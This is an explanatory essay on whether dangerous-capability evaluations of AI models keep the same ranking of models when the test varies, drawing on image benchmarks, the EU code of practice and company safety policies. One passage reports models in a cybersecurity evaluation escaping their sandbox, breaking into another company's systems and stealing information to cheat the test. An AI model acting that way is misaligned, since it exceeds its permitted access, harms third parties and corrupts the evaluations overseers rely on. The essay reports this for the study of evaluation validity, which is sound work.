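# Rank preservation as a validity test for dangerous-capability evaluations

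## What it means for a test to preserve the order of models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Typical subjects are cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scores are hard to use because they change with details that have little to do with the capability. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes choices at every stage of testing that affect the result, making any two scores hard to compare. Some researchers therefore care less about the exact scores and check whether a test keeps models in the same order when those details change, a property called rank preservation.

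The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, for example on why a laboratory procedure failed. In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a terminal, and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated network, and works on its own until it succeeds or runs out of time. Trials with people are slower and more expensive. One group works with an AI model, another works without it, and the organisers compare their results.

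*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Both studies measured what AI added, but neither ranked models against each other, which would require a separate group of participants for every model. Most evidence about how models rank therefore comes from question sets and agent tasks, where testing one more model takes comparatively little work.

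### Order, level, variant and flip

The order on a test is the ranking of a set of models from most to least capable. The level is how capable a model is in absolute terms, such as the share of tasks it solves. A variant is another version of the test meant to measure the same capability, perhaps with reworded questions or a different answer format. A flip is a reversal in the order of two models.

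Suppose three models take a test and two variants of it, with these scores out of 100:

| Version of the test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Reworded questions | 55 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| New answer format | 71 | 73 | 66 | 70 |

Rewording the questions lowers every model's score by 25 points. An evaluator who wants to know whether model A can solve three quarters of the tasks would conclude that it can from the original test but not from the reworded one. But A still leads B by ten points and B still leads C by ten, so no two models switch places.

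The new answer format leaves the average score unchanged, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would miss that B now scores higher than A. Both still score higher than C, so only one of the three pairs has changed order. Compared with the new format, the reworded test preserves the models' order better but is a worse guide to the level of their scores. Which failure matters more depends on whether a decision compares a model with a fixed threshold or with other models.

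### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if its result repeats. If the scores in the table come from 100 questions, B's lead over A in the new format amounts to two questions, and a second run could easily reverse it. Published comparisons often lack any check of this kind. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. (A benchmark is a standard test on which many developers compare their models.)

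Validity is whether a test supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat it as a property of the inference, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. They write this as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together yield an inference I. Even the modest inference that a model will do about as well on fresh examples of the same kind requires assuming that the test data are independent of the models, that the examples are independent draws from a single source, and that there are enough of them.

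The protocol study supports the modest conclusion that AI helped non-experts write protocols. The larger conclusion, that AI would help them make a virus, also requires assuming that a better protocol leads to success in the laboratory. The laboratory trial found no support for that assumption, at least for models of mid-2025.

A test can also be invalid even when its scores are repeatable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A model with stolen answers would get the same high score every time, but the score would no longer measure the skill the evaluators meant to test. The break-in is itself fairly strong evidence of cyber capability, however.

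Rank preservation tests more than reliability, because the evaluator changes the test instead of repeating it. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, it relates to external validity, which requires that results hold under relevant variations of the test. It relates much less to content validity, which is whether the test covers the task it is supposed to represent. For example, ten versions of a chemistry quiz may all rank models in the same order and still have little connection with making a weapon.

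### The evidence from image recognition

The idea that models' ranking is more robust than their scores comes from research on image recognition. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, was the field's central benchmark in the 2010s. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images in ten classes, served a similar role in quick experiments. By 2019 researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same public test images, and people reasonably suspected that the scores partly reflected familiarity with those images.

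Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by recreating the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. They went back to the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Then they tested a broad range of models from a decade of research on the new images.

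Accuracy on the new images fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, a network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place. The leading model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first. But only 0.4 points had separated these two on the old images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones, with a margin of error of about one point, so their switch is weak evidence of a real change in order.

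The relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line. For ImageNet it was:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. A rising line cannot change the order of models, so any flips come from the scatter of individual models around it. The slope also bears on the suspicion of overtuning. If recent models owed their gains to tuning on the old test images, those gains should have shrunk on new ones. Instead each point gained on the old test was worth 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

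Recht and colleagues themselves point out a gap in this argument. If tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the order and the slope would be the same. Likewise, leaked questions that raised all scores equally on a dangerous-capability test would not change the order of the models.

The leading explanation for the lower scores is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of candidate photographs, varying how often human labellers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test with the photographs that labellers chose most often, and 11.8 points lower with a selection that matched the original test's rate of agreement. This 14-point swing is about as wide as the spread among nearly all the convolutional networks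 (the dominant type of image model) that came after AlexNet. All the photographs had correct labels, and in each version the models' new accuracies still had a linear relationship to their old ones.

A simple model illustrates how this can happen. Give each AI model a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy of a model is

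Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Two models with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 76% and 64% when the mean difficulty μ is 0 and σ is 1. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 50%. Accuracy always rises with skill s, so no choice of μ and σ can reverse their order. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that each model has a single skill. If one model were better at finding software flaws and the other at exploiting them, a variant of the test with more exploitation could reverse their order.

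The new test sets were as close to the old ones as their makers could manage. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead designed a dataset, *ImageNot*, to differ from ImageNet in almost everything except size. ImageNot also has 1,000 classes with 1,000 examples each, but the classes are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet lacks. Software selected the pictures from a web crawl because their captions resembled the noun's dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

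Salaudeen and Hardt took nine well-known neural network architectures, from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They knew which ranking to expect, so they could have kept adjusting the training until that ranking appeared. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for all nine in advance.

Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot, but the architectures ranked in the same order on both. Their relative gains were also nearly identical. Dividing each architecture's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset gave two sets of ratios with a correlation of 0.99.

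This result is striking but narrower than it may first appear. The nine milestone designs are a small and fairly well spaced set, and flips tend to occur between close rivals. When the experimenters blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, the top two designs changed places on both datasets. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller, older image collections. The experiment also compared designs trained anew for each dataset, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation compares finished models and changes only the test, which is closer to what Recht and colleagues did. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending their finding to other uses of benchmarks, such as producing valid scores of a model's capabilities.

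In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes that model rankings replicate to a surprising degree from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. He therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, a test can work well even if every score it produces is specific to that test.

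### Why the order is less stable for language models

Hardt's essay explains why this record doesn't automatically carry over to language models. One reason is that people outside the developer usually don't know what a model was trained on. In the ImageNot experiment, all nine architectures were trained on the same million pictures. Language models are trained on vast crawls of the web, and a weaker model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. Hardt compares this to a worse student who crammed for the exam. He proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried this on language models in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

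The analogy only partly fits dangerous capabilities. An examiner may want to discount preparation, but a model that knows a lot of virology is more useful to an attacker than one that doesn't, however it acquired that knowledge. Familiarity with the specific test questions, however, should not count.

Hardt's other reason has to do with how benchmarks combine tasks. Language models can attempt almost anything, so developers compare them on many tasks and merge the results into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, analyse this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. When a benchmark ranks models by how often they beat other models across the tasks, adding a new model can change the order of the existing ones.

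Their example has three models and nine tasks. On four tasks the order is 1, 2, 3; on three tasks it is 2, 3, 1; and on the remaining two it is 3, 1, 2. Counting every pairwise comparison, models 1 and 2 have ten wins each and model 3 has seven, so the leaders are tied. Now model 4 enters. It never comes first on any task, and models 1, 2 and 3 keep their order relative to one another on all nine. But model 2 beats the newcomer nine times and model 1 beats it only six times. The totals become 19 and 16, and model 2 leads outright. (The paper prints 17 where the listed ranks give 16, which makes no difference to the outcome.)

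Ranking by average score avoids this problem, because a model's average does not depend on which other models are tested, but noise in one task can change the ranking. Suppose model A scores 90 and 50 on two yes-or-no tasks and model B scores 70 and 65. A leads on average, 70 to 67.5. If half the answers in the key for the first task are random, the expected scores on it fall to 70 and 60. A is still the better model on that task, but the averages are now 60 and 62.5, so B is ahead. Within a single task, such noise lowers the scores but does not change the expected order, much as with ImageNot's unchecked labels. In a suite, it also gives the noisy task less weight in the average.

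Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could go on real benchmarks. For eleven benchmarks that rank models by wins, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would disturb the ranking most. On more than half of these benchmarks, some top model could move by at least half the length of the ranking. For seven benchmarks that rank by average score, they added label noise and found that the more the order of models differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could shift (a correlation of 0.96). As a check, they split ImageNet into 20 artificial tasks, and its ranking barely moved.

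These are worst cases found by a search algorithm, and adding an ordinary model will usually change the ranking less. Still, the tasks in a suite that mixes hacking, virology and chemistry are likely to rank models differently. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by ranking models separately for each capability, and by reporting which models were compared whenever the ranking depends on wins.

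## Deciding whether a decision needs an order or a level

Before choosing tests, an evaluator should write down the decision the results will inform. A relative decision depends only on how models compare with one another. A threshold decision depends on whether a model passes a fixed level of capability.

Educational testing has names for this distinction. In a 1963 article, *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*, the psychologist Robert Glaser separated norm-referenced measures, which compare a student with other students, from criterion-referenced measures, which compare a student's performance with a fixed standard. A university choosing the best 100 of 500 applicants needs a norm-referenced measure, while a driving examiner needs a criterion-referenced one, because the examiner has to decide whether a candidate can drive, regardless of how well the other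 candidates drove.

A test's purpose also affects which questions belong in it. A question that every student answers correctly adds nothing to a ranking, so a designer who wants to rank students will drop it, even if it covers what the course was meant to teach. Similarly, a biology test could separate models very well after its designers removed every question that all the models get right, but it would then be a poor guide to how much biology the models know.

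### Relative decisions

A company that calls its new model the best at finding software flaws is making a relative claim, and so is a government that compares one country's models with another's. But estimating how far one side lags, as the US government did for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, requires more than the order of the models.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" partly by comparing models. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with such risk, and a voluntary code of practice describes how providers can meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, explain in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the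 core of the Act's definition requires the risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To apply that part of the definition, a regulator has to know which models are the most advanced, but not how dangerous any of them is.

The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Only a handful of models were above that threshold when the Act passed. The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will be above the threshold within a few years. A fixed threshold is a poor substitute for a relative definition because it stays the same as the leading models advance.

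Another rule in the chapter is purely relative. Providers must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Presumably a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. But the chapter does not specify how to measure "inferior", and a model could be worse than the downloadable one overall but better at virology.

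Company policies also contain relative rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. An order alone cannot show whether a new model meets this condition. If the model leads by one point, someone must decide whether the lead is real and big enough to matter.

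Anthropic's policy also allows arguments about marginal risk, which hold that the risk from the company's models is relatively lower given the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. If Anthropic relies partly on such an argument to go ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

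Marginal arguments have a serious weakness. If every developer's models gain 20 points in a year, the order stays the same and each company can still truthfully claim to be no worse than its rivals, even though all of them may now have dangerous models. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total risk.

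### Threshold decisions

The main capability criteria in the leading companies' safety frameworks are thresholds. One Anthropic threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

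OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without a person directing every step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The wording may change, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses fixed levels, called critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm.

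These thresholds do not depend on a model's place in a ranking. They are not test scores either, so someone must judge which results would show that a model can "significantly help" a science graduate. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a case that each model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety buffer, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

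A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. As an example of "otherwise", Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which helps to keep the threshold fixed. Without a dated baseline, evaluators might compare each model with last year's, and a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any single one seeming to add much.

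Some thresholds require measuring the speed of progress as well as a level. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, or if the company expects it to, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. Ranking models doesn't show how fast they are improving, because the order is the same whether they came out a month or a year apart. Scores would help only if ten points represented the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

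In practice, the judgement may not rest on a test of any existing model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. In safety documentation dated the day before, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

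### Which errors cancel

The case for relying on order is that many errors affect all models alike. Suppose that model A has a true level t_A and that its measured score is

m_A = t_A + b + e_A,

where b is an error that all the models share and e_A is an error specific to A. The measured difference between models A and B is then

m_A − m_B = (t_A − t_B) + (e_A − e_B).

The shared error b cancels out. A strict grader, a short time limit or clumsy tools might lower every score, but an evaluator who only wants to know which model is better does not need to know by how much. This saves a lot of work, because estimating b would require knowing how the models would do on a test without these faults.

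The cancellation is exact only when the error is the same number of points for every model. Suppose a tenth of the tasks, otherwise typical of the test, are broken and no model can solve them. Each model loses a tenth of its score, so true levels of 65, 55 and 45 become 58.5, 49.5 and 40.5. The order stays the same, but A's lead over B shrinks from 10 points to 9. Errors specific to one model do not cancel. If the tools suit A and add five points to its score alone, its lead is five points too large.

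For a threshold decision, the shared error is the one that does the damage. Say that a model counts as dangerous if its true level is above 50. The broken tasks have already moved model B from 55 to just below that line. If the test instead lowers every score by 20 points, the result is worse:

| Model | True level | Measured score | Really above 50? | Measured above 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 45 | Yes | No |
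| B | 55 | 35 | Yes | No |
| C | 45 | 25 | No | No |

The measured order is perfect, and even the gaps between the models are right, yet the evaluator clears two dangerous models.

More variants will not reveal the problem if they share the same fault. Ten versions of the test with the same clumsy tools would agree on the order, but all their scores would be 20 points too low. A variant with better tools would reveal the problem by changing the scores, even if the order stayed the same. If A's score rises from 45 to 60, the evaluator learns that 45 understated what A can do. An evaluator who recorded only that the order held would miss this.

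Some ranking errors do not change a threshold decision. If two models with true levels of 80 and 78 score 77 and 79, their order is wrong, but both are far above the threshold of 50, so both need the safeguards.

### Using a reference model

A comparison can answer a threshold question if evaluators already know the true level of one of the models. Suppose the table also included a model R with a true level of exactly 50, which the faulty test scores at 30. A and B score higher than R, and C scores lower, so evaluators can place all three on the correct side of the threshold without knowing that the scores are 20 points too low.

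Evaluators are unlikely to find a reference model exactly at the line. If they have one that is known to be safe but lies somewhere below the line, they can conclude only that models ranking below it are also safe. Models ranking above it could be on either side of the line. If the reference is known to be dangerous, models ranking above it are dangerous too, and those below it are uncertain. With one reference of each kind, evaluators need to directly assess only the models that rank between them.

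One expensive laboratory trial could help establish a reference model's level, and cheaper tests could then rank other models against it. This method is least useful for the most advanced new models, because a model that ranks above every safe reference still needs its own assessment. It is better suited to smaller or cheaper models and to models from developers who are catching up.

Anthropic has used comparison with an earlier model to decide when to examine a new one more closely. In a policy update of 10 February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold as it then stood, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. For this reason, when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus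 4.5's capabilities. Judging which of two models is more capable is easier than judging whether a model has reached a fixed level. If the company wrongly concludes that a new model is more capable, it writes an unnecessary report.

### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU code uses a reference model for the opposite purpose, to excuse some models from scrutiny. The rule is in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter, and it works separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The provider first needs a "safe reference model". A model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

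- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, the provider has completed the full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the model's report.
- The provider has "sufficient visibility" into characteristics such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a provider's own models. It also does so for other models if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
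- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions of its own:

- After working through the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for how harm could happen.
- The new model's scores on the relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error".
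- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The benchmarks can be "light-weight" but must be at least state of the art, and they must cover general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The provider must run them under the chapter's ordinary rules for evaluations. It may ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. It must leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

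The condition is stricter than a comparison of averages because it covers all the scores. Suppose the reference model scores 60 on general reasoning, 50 on virology and 40 on hacking, and a new model scores 45, 58 and 30. The new model has a lower average, 44 against 50, but scores eight points higher on virology. It would probably fail the condition for biological risk, though it could still meet it for cyberattacks.

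The rule gets stricter as benchmarks are added. Suppose the new model and the reference are equally capable, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark, independently of the others. With five benchmarks, the new model will score below the reference on all of them only about 3% of the time. Without some allowance for small differences, the rule would reject most of the models that deserve to pass.

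A model that passes is free of several duties, which the text in the Future of Life Institute's copy spreads over four places:

- The provider does not have to bring in independent external evaluators to test the model (Appendix 3.5).
- After release, it does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5).
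- It does not have to update the model's report every six months, provided the model passes for every systemic risk that the provider has identified (Measure 7.6).
- It does not have to publish a summary of that report. If all its models pass, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either (Measure 10.2).

The provider must still run its own evaluations and report to the AI Office. It must also justify in that report how the two models meet the conditions (Measure 7.3).

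The argument for the exemption is proportionality, which the chapter adopts as a general principle. Qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and their time is better spent on a new frontier model than on a weaker version of one that has already passed. The argument against it is that each lifted duty gives someone outside the company a view of the model. If the provider has compared the models badly, the exemption removes some of the people most likely to notice.

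### How a reference model can mislead

An error in assessing the reference model carries over to every model that evaluators compare with it. If they believe R is at 50 when it is at 60, they will clear every model whose true level is between 50 and 60. The EU rule is exposed to this error because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the code. According to the drafters, the most advanced models of that time included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A record of use without disaster is some evidence that a model is safe, but not much when the harm is rare and catastrophic. A trial that found no significant effect would not settle the matter either, because a small trial can miss a modest effect.

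Small increases can also add up. The chapter does not expressly prohibit using a model that qualified by comparison as the reference for the next one. If each of ten successive models scored one point more than the last, every step might look minor, but the tenth would be ten points above the original reference. Comparing each new model with the original would avoid this.

Ranking models above or below a reference also assumes that the capability has only one dimension, but Anthropic's two weapons thresholds suggest that it has more. A science graduate who wants to make a known weapon needs clear guidance through standard methods, whereas a well-resourced team that wants a new one needs original design work. A model could be worse than the reference at the first task and better at the second, which would make it less dangerous than the reference when used by the graduate but more dangerous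 when used by the team. The EU condition on benchmark scores covers this case only if the benchmarks test both skills. Otherwise the provider has to notice the difference and consider it under the other two conditions.

Finally, a reference model's level can change after its assessment. Suppose the reference was safe at 45 and a new model is at 43. Someone then releases a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions), and both models gain ten points. The new model still ranks below the reference, but both are now above the line of 50. The line can also move, because better defences raise the capability an attacker needs to do serious harm and cheaper laboratory equipment lowers it.

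The code provides for some of these changes. A provider may have to update a model's report if the model gets access to more tools or more computing power when in use, or if a similar model is involved in a serious incident. If a reference model loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another one that supports the comparison. If it finds none, it must treat the newer model as subject to the whole code and complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

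## Choosing the test variants and the models

A rank-preservation check is informative only if the test could fail it. Before running a variant, an evaluator should write down what a change in the models' ranking would mean. Adding a comma to each question is too small a change to alter the ranking. Replacing a virology quiz with a hacking contest might change the ranking completely, but that would not show a flaw in the quiz.

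### Changes that leave the task intact and changes that alter it

Rewording a question, shuffling its answer options or writing new questions of the same kind does not change what a model has to know. If two models swap ranks after such a change, and the swap is too large to be chance, it counts against the test, because the original ranking depended partly on something other than the capability. But longer tasks, open answers and new task structures change what a model has to do, so a swap may mean only that the two models have different strengths.

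| Change | What stays the same | Likely meaning of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | The knowledge needed and the answer | The order depended on wording |
| Shuffled answer options | Everything except position | One model favours certain positions |
| Fresh questions of the same kind | The skill | One model had seen the old questions |
| Open answers instead of options | The topic | One model recognises answers better than it produces them |
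| Longer task | The field and the type of goal | One model is better at planning or recovering from mistakes |
| New task structure | Perhaps only the name of the capability | The two tests measure different skills |

Translating the questions, replacing the scaffold and changing the prompt or scoring rule also produce variants, with complications of their own.

A model ranking that stays the same when the task changes is better evidence than one that stays the same when questions are reworded, because changing the task can alter the ranking in more ways. If the ranking changes, the evaluator has to decide which version of the test is closer to the harm being assessed. Where multiple-choice and open-answer tests rank models differently, the open-answer test is probably the better guide, because someone trying to grow a virus would not have a list of answers to choose from.

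### Paul's prediction

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Dipam Paul (2026) uses this distinction to predict that variants that preserve a test's structure will keep models in the same order, while variants that alter it will produce a collapse. Paul reasons that a ranking needs only reliability, whereas a claim about capability needs results that generalise beyond the benchmark.

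For paraphrases, Paul reports a Kendall's τ above 0.9 across 264,761 reworded questions. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. The question count matches that in Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, so the result is presumably theirs. They had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six general benchmarks and tested 34 models. On every benchmark, τ between the models' ranking on the original questions and their ranking on the rewordings was above 0.9.

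The scores were less stable. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the rewordings and only one did better. On average, rewording led models to give at least two different answers to 15–30% of the questions.

Paul's other two comparisons each pair a benchmark with its successor. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, mainly in Python. SWE-bench Pro has 731 in several programming languages, according to *REAgent* (2026). The score fell from 93.9% on Verified to 77.8% on Pro, and Paul reports that the rankings held. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games. The score fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and Paul does not report in the abstract whether the rankings held. With scores this close to zero, one lucky success could determine a model's rank.

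The order therefore held for the paraphrases and the SWE-bench pair, but the ARC-AGI comparison is evidence only about scores. SWE-bench Pro also fits the prediction poorly, because Paul counts it as structurally new, yet the order held and a 16-point fall is hardly a collapse. Someone needs to classify each change before seeing the results, because otherwise any change that causes a collapse can be called structural afterwards and the prediction can never fail.

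Rewording can also change the order of the models. *PROOF* (2026), a study of how reliably models answer factual questions, tested neutral rewordings on 18 models. The same concise instruction lowered one model's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8, enough to close a gap of 41 points. These are the most extreme results in a large table, but a much smaller difference would be enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

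### Rewritten tests of dangerous knowledge

WMDP is a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. Shuffling the options would not reveal this flaw, because the longest option is still the longest wherever it appears. A small model, Gemma 2B, answered 172 questions correctly under all 24 orders of the options. It also answered 39 of these correctly under all 24 orders when the question was missing.

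*Deep Ignorance* (2025) identified questions with shortcuts by showing three models only the answer options. All three chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. Removing the 405 questions left 868, on which scores were substantially lower than on the questions with shortcuts.

Both projects used WMDP to check whether they had kept or removed dangerous knowledge in a model, not to rank models. To test whether the ranking holds, an evaluator could rank models separately on the 405 shortcut questions and on the other 868. Comparing the 868 with the full test would be less informative, because they make up two thirds of it and the rankings would agree partly because of that overlap. If the rankings on the 405 and the 868 differed, the full test would be measuring exam technique as well as biology.

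Rewording a virology test takes more care than rewording general knowledge questions. Lunardi and colleagues left out GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because they considered it impractical to paraphrase. Even among the ordinary questions they used, GPT-4o mini refused to reword 31, typically because the content triggered its safety mechanisms. Refusals would probably be more common with virology questions, and a specialist would have to check that each reworded question still had the same answer.

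### Rewritten hacking tasks

Code is easier to check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a planted weakness to find a secret string, the flag. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool that rewrites these challenges without changing what the program does, then runs the known solution to confirm that it still works. They used 16 Python challenges from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode, with 24 versions of each, including the original. Thirteen model configurations each attempted every version five times.

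| Version | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| The same combination after renaming | 55.7% |
| Compressed and encrypted by an obfuscation tool (12 versions) | 22.9–28.8% |

Every version has the same weakness, so the task is formally unchanged, but solving an obfuscated version usually involves noticing that the code is compressed and writing a script to unpack it. The combined additions nearly doubled tool calls, from 4,440 to 8,776. Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from runs that used up their limit of 200,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). If two models swap ranks on the hardest versions, the reason could therefore be that one unpacks code better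 or uses fewer tokens, even if the original test correctly ranked their ability to exploit the weakness.

The experiment provides much less evidence about order than about scores. Honarvar and colleagues ranked the configurations over all the versions together, so their ranking does not show whether the order changed from one version to another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first and Mistral's Magistral Medium last. From second to twelfth place, each configuration's margin of error overlapped with its neighbour's. Nearly every attempt at the original challenges succeeded, so those challenges could hardly have provided an order to preserve. Honarvar and colleagues had chosen challenges that leading models could already solve because they wanted to see what would make those models fail.

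Public hacking tasks that still separate strong models are getting hard to find. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Models can also tie at the top for different reasons. Paul describes two that both score 100% but differ about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrase. When a variant separates tied models, it reveals a difference between them without reversing their ranking.

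### Leaked questions

Models may have seen a public test, or its solutions, during training. One way to check is to test them on tasks created after training. *CTFusion* (2026) compared hacking agents on live competitions with the same agents on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. Most combinations of model and agent had more than twice the success rate on the old challenges. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reports the figures as 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the live ones. Competition ratings suggest that the two sets are broadly similar in difficulty, but *CTFusion* says it is highly challenging to separate the effect of difficulty from that of leaks.

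*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examined whether leaks helped some models more than others, which the figures above do not show. The study used the answers of 47 public models to the original questions from four general benchmarks, to paraphrases of them and to newly written questions. The models' order on the original questions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with their order on the paraphrases (1 means an identical order), and no model moved more than three places. The correlation with their order on the new questions was 0.972.

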